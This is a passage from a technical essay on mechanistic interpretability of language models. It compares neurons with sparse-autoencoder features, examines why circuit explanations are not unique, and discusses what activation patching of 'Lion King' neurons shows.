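| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The two trends are compatible because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. A researcher accounting for everything that mattered for one token would still have more to examine in the larger model. The original figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model that Tigges and colleagues used needed 12% of them.

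The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, so the sorting itself caused much of the effect. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which word the token is.

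### Unrelated inputs with one output

Most of the evidence so far concerns what activates a neuron, but one can also examine what the neuron contributes. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If the neuron served two unrelated concepts, one would expect that list to contain components related to each.

In work for an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also describe a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose inputs look unrelated until its output is examined. It helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description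 of its inputs doesn't mention John.

The 1% figure depends on the tool for reading the neurons' outputs, because a second concept that the tool can't express wouldn't count. Still, the figure may help explain some of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons. Most automatic labels describe only the text that activates a neuron, so they can make a neuron with one simple effect look incoherent.

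### Circuits made of neurons

Extracted features would have a clear practical advantage over neurons if a behaviour involved thousands of neurons but only a few features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used four types of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

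1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the right verb. This is the change in the unit's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the rate at which the preference rises with that activation.
3. Build a circuit from the units with the largest contributions, and set every other unit to its average.
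4. Test the circuit on 40 new pairs.

If P is the preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

[P(circuit alone) − P(everything ablated)] / [P(full model) − P(everything ablated)]

For instance, if P is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. A perfect circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues also ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the network, which should give a score of 0.

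With about 200 neurons, the scores were nearly perfect on both tests. For the same accuracy, circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues got this result by making two changes to the method rather than the model.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of its neurons. The output mixes the neurons together in the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary, as the example of the rotated stream showed. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits of features until Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each unit's contribution. The standard method averages the rate in step 2 over several points between the two sentences. The new method, called RelP, calculates the rate once, in a copy of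 the model that has linear approximations in place of the nonlinear steps. They ran all the final tests on the original model.

Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term, because they are the parts the network computes with. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". But a small circuit doesn't imply that each of its neurons has one meaning, and subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour. The argument for neurons also applies only to MLP blocks, so it gives no natural coordinates for the residual stream.

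Choosing neurons also doesn't settle how to count units. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that carried out one step of a longer inference, such as going from a city to its state. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups by recording which neurons were influential together across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

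Removing the six neurons greatly changed the model's predictions after "an" (median KL divergence 4.99). Keeping these six and four neurons that are always active, while removing all other MLP neurons in the same layers, gave a divergence of only 0.053. The group therefore seems to be the natural unit for this rule. Cammarata counts poles, and Tigges and colleagues divide neurons further by the computations they take part in. All of them work with neurons, but they would count different numbers of units in the network.

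### Features that change with the random seed

Neurons are part of the network itself, but the features in a dictionary come from an autoencoder, a second network that researchers train, so they may depend on that training. A simple test is to train two autoencoders on the same activations and change only the random seed, which determines their starting weights. If the features belong to the original network, both autoencoders should find them.

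In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 features for one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders with the ReLU and sparsity penalty described earlier were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of breaking down activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

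Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same change to a concept can change the network in different ways, depending on the extractor. Two auditors who each turned down "deception" in their own dictionary might therefore be making different changes to the network.

The 70% of features that didn't recur may still be real, because each dictionary might contain a different sample of a longer list. Suppose the network has N features, all equally easy to find, and each run finds a random 131,000 of them. Two runs would then share 131,000/N of their features on average, so an overlap of 30% would imply a list of about 437,000. Each run would also miss any given feature with a probability of 0.7, so only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the features in a tenth run should be absent from the first nine.

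Real features are not equally easy to find, so the numbers wouldn't fit exactly. But if new features stopped appearing after enough runs, that would support the idea of a fixed list. If they kept appearing at nearly the same rate, the dictionaries would look more like many possible ways of describing the same activations.

### Features that break up in larger dictionaries

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary could be both complete and made of features that don't break down further.

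One experiment tested whether a dictionary of features was complete by adding features from a larger dictionary. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, which means the smaller dictionary was incomplete and had missed the information they carried.

To find out whether the larger dictionary's features were basic, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions. It often split a feature into several simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts that stood for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features in the smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore finds more features, but some of them are combinations of features that a smaller one lists separately.

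This goes beyond feature splitting, because no autoencoder size gives both properties. With autoencoders, the list of features changes with the researcher's choice of size, even though the network stays the same. Cammarata's image models show a similar pattern, with one car neuron in a small model and many in a large one, but those are different networks, each with a definite number of neurons.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

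A method that finds the concepts a network has learned should find few in an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic labelling procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results with a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used standard statistics to find parts of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. They tested so many places in the brain that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that feature attribution, probing and even causal analyses of networks can likewise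 produce plausible explanations when there is nothing to explain.

The comparison is useful, but the result with autoencoders is probably due less to chance than to the information a random network still passes on about its input. If the word "bridge" always gives similar activations, an autoencoder can find a direction for them, and "the word 'bridge'" will be an accurate label. The feature is real in that it tracks something, but the regularity comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. For the same reason, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt could read simple variables from a random network with a linear probe.

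Heap and colleagues' result therefore shows that a high labelling score is not evidence of a learned feature, but it doesn't show that the features of trained networks are artefacts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. Random weights seem unlikely to produce a feature that responds to all of these.

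Claims about neurons need the same control, in which researchers use the same procedure to describe the neurons of a random copy with the same architecture. If the agents' descriptions predicted activity just as well in the random copy, Goodfire's scores would be weak evidence of what training had produced.

### When only one answer fits

Méloux and colleagues think the field is vulnerable to false discoveries partly because many of its questions are not identifiable. Squires and Ravikumar's framework shows what researchers must assume for a concept-extraction method to have a unique answer.

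An explanation can be described by how often each combination of concepts occurs and a rule for how concepts produce activations, which may involve chance. Two explanations are equivalent if they predict the same activations with the same frequencies. Concept extraction is identifiable if the equivalent explanations that the assumptions allow differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of the concepts.

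Some assumption about chance is needed first. In the earlier example with the activations u and v, one explanation used two concepts that each always produced the same activation, while in the other, what one concept produced depended on chance. To exclude such cases, Squires and Ravikumar assume that every allowed rule gives each combination of concepts its own code, then applies the same random step to the codes. This step might add a fixed kind of noise to the activations or do nothing, but it must not make two different patterns of codes look the same.

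Under this assumption, they prove that equivalent explanations are translations of each other. Anyone who knows the concepts in either one can work out the concepts in the other. This rules out explanations that differ in what information is present, but it leaves many ways of dividing that information into concepts. In Othello, "black or white" together with whose turn it is can be translated into "mine or yours" together with whose turn it is, so this result alone would not favour one over the other.

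Researchers can narrow the possible explanations further only by assuming more about the concepts and about the rule. A translation leads to a rival explanation only if both sets of assumptions permit it. If the only translations left are trivial ones, such as reordering the concepts, the explanation is unique apart from those changes.

Suppose the rule is linear, so each activation is a sum of concept directions multiplied by their strengths. A translation can then rotate the concepts by 45 degrees, replacing c₁ and c₂ with (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. Suppose also that the concepts are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the other. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, the new concepts are independent too, so the translation is still allowed and there is no unique answer. If each is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the new concepts are dependent,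 which rules out this translation.

| c₁ and c₂ | (c₁ + c₂)/√2 | (c₁ − c₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 and −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Whether one of the new concepts is zero depends on whether the other is, so they are not independent and the assumption excludes them. Independent component analysis uses this kind of reasoning and is one of the cases the framework covers.

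Now suppose a researcher assumes sparsity instead of independence. The original concepts are always both active, and the sizes of their strengths add up to 2. In the new version, only one concept is active at a time, with a strength of 1.41, so training a sparse autoencoder would favor it. Each assumption leads to a definite answer, but the answers differ even though the activations are identical in both versions.

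*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if the underlying variables are sparse, activations can't be negative, and their total energy is limited, then the best code gives each neuron a single variable. This offers a reason why clean neurons might exist and why sparse autoencoders often work. It doesn't show that current language models have such neurons. Many neurons in these models can have negative activations, which is why Cammarata counts two poles. Each variable can also have its own neuron only if there are at least as many neurons as variables, and under the superposition hypothesis there are fewer.

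Proofs of this kind apply to the best solution given unlimited data, which training may not reach. Comparing losses can therefore help explain why dictionaries trained from different random seeds have different features. If their losses are equally low, the training objective itself probably doesn't favour one dictionary over the other. If one has a clearly lower loss, the other may just be a worse solution, and better training might make them agree.

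### What would settle it

A fair comparison of neurons and extracted features would test both in the same way. Researchers could take one layer of a language model and use the same procedure to describe its neurons, the features from several autoencoders, and some random directions. Judges who didn't know which kind of unit they had would then use the descriptions to predict when each unit would be active, including on near misses such as "Thursday" for a unit that responds to "Wednesday", and how changing the unit would affect the output. Repeating the test on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of any success came from the text alone. inneratom-ai plans part of such a test, a labelling study of the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

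If neurons did better than features on every measure, in many layers and models, Cammarata would be largely right about MLP blocks. The case that features are the network's own units would be much stronger if they did better than neurons and dictionaries with different seeds and sizes began to contain the same ones. Neurons might also prove better for tracing computations and features better for detecting concepts. That would support Williams and colleagues' view that different divisions suit different purposes, unless somebody found another set of units that did better than both.

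## Does a behaviour have one circuit?

Researchers who agree on a network's units can still disagree about which units produce a behaviour, and how. In networks small enough to check every possibility, many circuits pass the tests for the same behaviour. Researchers still often write about "the" circuit for a task, such as the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between two names, though that wording would be justified if only one circuit passed.

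### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, so an explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. Two of the possible formulas are:

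(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| Which inputs are true | A OR B | A AND B | First formula | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | False | False | False | False | False | False |
| Only A | True | False | True | True | False | True |
| Only B | True | False | True | False | True | True |
| Both | True | True | False | False | False | False |

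The two formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are true matches a step in the first formula but none in the second. There are 56 formulas up to three levels deep that give these outputs using AND, OR and NOT.

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed the logic gates that each neuron could be computing. On average, a circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

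One neuron can fit several gates because its activation is a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as true, and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and trying to match each algorithm's intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 non-redundant mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings in the same network.

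The count of 85 circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. A circuit that computes XOR on its own also may not be the one that the full network relies on. The two-algorithm result is harder to dismiss, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps and both passed a causal test on the whole network.

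Méloux and colleagues also trained similar networks on various logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

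Increasing the number of gates that a network of fixed size had to compute at once, up to about four, had the opposite effect and reduced the number of explanations. The network may have had less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models learn far more tasks but are also far larger, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect matters more for them.

Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to use as few connections as possible, so the smallest circuit that works may not be the one the network uses. Even a single smallest circuit could have more than one interpretation, since the neuron that adds its inputs could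 be computing either AND or OR.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers can extract many circuits for one behaviour in a language model and compare them, though they cannot list every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, which left the copying rule unchanged.

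The study used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh sets of prompts for each. It ran ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The pruning threshold was the same for all circuits from a given model.

The researchers measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged nearly 0.8 in the smallest model but less than 0.4 in the largest. Someone who saw only this might conclude that the largest model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words, but other tests pointed to a shared mechanism:

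- Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one condition. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own.
- In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly common edges lacked.
- Swapping late activations between prompts with rare and common words made those four models give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

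Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They attribute it to redundant edges, since small differences between prompts can change which ones ACDC keeps. Even with words from the same frequency band, only 21–27% of the largest model's edges appeared in all three circuits.

As one control, they compared each circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each circuit outperformed all of them. They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms when these exist. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. In those models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

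The study covers one family of models and two tasks, the second being a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement that gave similar results. It also treats an edge as the same wherever it acts in the text, so it could miss differences between positions. The complete circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones.

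### Different settings and different statements

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied whether analysts who make different but defensible choices would say the same thing about a model. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was choosing between two names. Mahale varied seven choices:

- how to score the edges
- how to ablate them
- which corrupted prompts to use
- how to measure a circuit's success
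- how strict a threshold to apply
- which prompt template to use
- which random sample of prompts to draw

All the options came from published methods, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

A program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two analyses give different statements:

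flip rate = 1 − [sum over all statements c of n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, and n_c is the number that give statement c. If five out of ten analyses give "early", four give "late" and one gives "middle", the sum is 20 + 12 + 0 = 32. The flip rate is 1 − 32/90, or 64%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. Analyses most often attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). Standardising the measure of success reduced the flip rate more than standardising any other single choice, but only to 59.4%.

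Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among discovered circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate was only 27.5%. When Mahale compared random circuits of equal size, they flipped more often, at 42.3%. Overall, random circuits of matching sizes flipped less often than the discovered ones (67.7%), but size distorts this comparison because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of GPT-2 small and so always leads to the same statement.

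Mahale also tested whether the circuits were versions of one mechanism, by checking whether they got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but they could do that by chance if each was right often enough. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues found that theirs were.

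### Why the two studies disagree

Some of this conflict is only apparent. Mahale's statements describe a circuit's location and size, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compared what circuits do. The statements could differ for two circuits that do the same job because one includes more unnecessary edges.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, but the quality of the circuits may explain much of it. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, roughly the same as guessing between two names. They stayed in the study largely because almost no circuits failed one test of success, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does. This test accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses. Two circuits that perform close to chance should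 be uncorrelated, even if the full model has only one mechanism.

The search methods may have contributed. Mahale's methods estimate each edge's importance separately and keep the highest-ranked edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a similar method and found that its circuits, when they were the same size as the ACDC circuits, recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of their larger models.

Kappa was also close to zero for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. This result counts more against a shared mechanism, though kappa then depends on a small number of errors.

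Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits prompt by prompt and found agreement on 78–93% of prompts in the larger models, but they didn't correct for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The agreement is poor evidence of a shared mechanism, so their case depends on the tests that moved edges and activations between conditions. Mahale did not run those tests.

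The models and tasks also differed. Mahale plans to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, which would show whether the result is specific to GPT-2 small.

### Two accurate circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Mahale's model and task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, and their results suggest that bad circuits aren't the whole explanation. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Each circuit always ranked the right name higher, even with all the other edges set to zero.

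Overlap counts every edge equally, so it may overstate how different these circuits are. After 20 searches, only 11 edges were common to all the circuits, but those 11 were over 90% accurate on their own, and three of them alone were 86.7% accurate. When Chen and colleagues removed these three from the circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. The circuits seem to share a small core of edges, while the rest vary from one search to the next.

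Chen and colleagues disagree that the core is essential. When they split the prompts by the order of the two names, they found good circuits for each order that did not include the three edges. The model may handle the two orders differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that standard methods would miss such a difference, because they average over the prompts and return a single circuit.

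The three edges also show why a circuit that can do a task may not be the one the model uses. They run from the input through the first MLP block and a single attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, a type of head that makes names less probable. On its own, it could still favour the right name if it suppressed the repeated name more than the right one, but in the full model it makes the right answer less probable.

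Requiring circuits to match more of the model's behaviour made them more alike. When Chen and colleagues tried another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 if the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 if they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The XOR networks likewise had fewer explanations when they had more to compute.

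### Why an audit needs two analysts to agree

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documents that describe the system's general logic. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation. Circuits could supply evidence for both, but Mahale argues that a regulator can rely on them only if a second competent analyst would report a compatible result. Otherwise, the document may reflect the analyst's settings as much as the model. A company could also try many settings and file the most reassuring result.

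If one analyst reported that the ferry model reacts to storm words and another reported that it estimates wave height, the regulator would not know what to expect on new routes.

Mahale proposes that whoever files a statement should list the defensible ways to do the analysis, run them all, and report how often they agree. The evidence is acceptable at a tolerance α if

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

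A tolerance of 0.2 requires at least 80% of the analyses to agree. Agreement on the statements about GPT-2 small was 41.1%. It was 72.9% in a simpler version for people affected by a decision, which had only two possible statements.

This rule has the advantage that regulators don't have to decide which settings are right. But agreement doesn't show that a statement is accurate. Mahale's largest random circuits always produced the same statement, so they would pass perfectly. Analysts can also agree by being vague. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar trade-off between consistency and specificity in the choice of units. Circuits made of whole components were fairly consistent across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task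 but varied between examples. An audit would therefore also need evidence that the agreed statement is informative and true.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. Its main example is a dispute between two peer-reviewed analyses of the same behaviour.

### The dispute over group multiplication

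The dispute is about small networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering items, and five items have 120 possible permutations. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation equivalent to performing both in turn. Mathematicians call this group multiplication.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks combine permutations using matrices, or grids of numbers. Each permutation can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination. Such a system is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two input permutations and picks the permutation whose matrix best matches the product.

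In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets and rule out wrong answers. The simplest case uses the fact that every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. When two permutations are combined, the result is even or odd by the same rule as when adding two numbers. One neuron receives +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and the signs are reversed for the right permutation.

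| Left | Right | Sum | After the ReLU | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The answer must be odd if the neuron is active but could be odd or even if it is inactive, so the network needs another neuron to cover the remaining case. Other neurons track facts such as whether item 1 ends up in position 5. There are 25 such facts for five items, and together they identify every permutation.

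Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices was also consistent with the networks using cosets. For example, the networks' weights concentrate on particular representations, but they would also do this if the networks used cosets. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the even-odd case, where each matrix is a single number.

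Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2. In the table, this lets one neuron detect both odd cases, so the network should do better if it uses cosets. Its average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They say the matrix account doesn't predict this.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both analyses described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how they work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For permutations of five items, this can be a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Neurons with this structure have both properties that the earlier papers described.

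Their account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The common representation needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy. Across 100 networks, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. The fault may lie in how Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, so this result doesn't refute it.

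The reconciliation is therefore only partial. The answer may also differ between networks trained on this task. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a network's representations vary with the random seed. As a result, two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing the circuits directly

Researchers could resolve the conflict over language models by applying the same tests to circuits from both kinds of study. They would keep only circuits that closely match the full model's probabilities, then check whether edges and activations transfer between them. When errors are rare, comparing the circuits' probabilities on each prompt would give more information than comparing only which answers are right. Researchers should also run the same searches on a model with random weights to see whether they find accurate circuits there too.

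If nearly all the good circuits shared a core that worked across prompts, most of the differences between them would probably come from the search used to find them. If a model had two independent mechanisms for the behaviour, ablating either one should leave the behaviour intact, while ablating both should destroy it.

One of Chen and colleagues' results counts against independent mechanisms in GPT-2 small. After they removed the first of their two circuits, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit may depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the model's other remaining edges may interfere with it. Restoring the shared edges would help to distinguish between these explanations.

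Several incompatible explanations might still pass every test, as they did for XOR. Researchers could then report all the explanations they found and which predictions those explanations have in common. An auditor of the ferry model could rely on a prediction about storms on the open sea if it followed from every explanation that passed. The auditor could ask for more tests in sheltered harbours, where the explanations' predictions differ.

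## Does changing a component show what it means?

Two analysts could agree about which parts of a network produce an answer and still disagree about what those parts stand for. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, summarises an example from Goodfire's essay, in which Cammarata argues that neurons are already legible. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain's name. The Goodfire researchers used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero's name, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

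Unlike a correlation, this shows that the neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that "Lion King" is the right name for them. They could stand for the film, for the fact that Scar killed Simba's father, or for something the model needs in every riddle. Yavuz adds that the public write-up doesn't explain how the researchers chose the number 18, how they removed the neurons, or what happens if they remove only some of them.

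Yavuz studied such questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters because the original model was too large for the available hardware. The results are therefore not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

### Neurons that matter for every capital

The first experiment gave the smallest model ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin (the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's) and selected 12 neurons based on how much setting them to zero reduced it.

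Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing the group. The group also mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing it cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

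Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with other values.

| Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other right letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

Each neuron had nearly the same activation for every question. The activations had a typical size of 2.53, but they typically differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing a neuron therefore changed its activation about 20 times as much as replacing it with that average. Zeroing removed a steady signal that the model needs to answer, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal had anything to do with Paris. Similarly, cutting the power to the ferry company's server would stop the model's replies about storms, even though the power supply doesn't represent storms.

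The group's success on new questions now seems like a reason to doubt that its neurons carry information about Paris. If they did, they should have mattered less for other cities, but the same neuron had the largest effect in all ten questions, even with the options swapped. The group may represent something the questions share, such as the request for a letter. Swaps between capital questions can't test this, because the request is the same in all of them.

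### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

The second experiment was closer to Goodfire's. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate name, "Simba", to the right answer, "Scar".

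| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The whole group was rarely necessary, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This doesn't show that each subset is a complete "Simba" mechanism, because whether such subsets exist can depend on how confident the model is. Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 2.5, any three will flip the answer, so two subsets can each flip it without sharing a neuron. If the model is more confident and the margin is 4.5, flipping the answer takes at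 least five neurons, and any two sets of five share at least four.

The results fit this picture fairly well. Effects built up gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this difference needs to be tested on new data.

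Unlike the capitals neurons, these groups were specific to their questions. When Yavuz patched them in their own question, this removed 152–189% of the margin, where anything over 100% flips the answer. Patching the same neurons also had strong effects on rephrasings. But in a different two-step question, patching them using the new question's own first step typically removed only 9–18% of the margin.

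It is less clear that they carry "Simba". Patching them with values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the margin, although this varied a lot between questions. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require the right intermediate name. But the patch from the first step also made that name more likely, typically raising its logit by 4.1.

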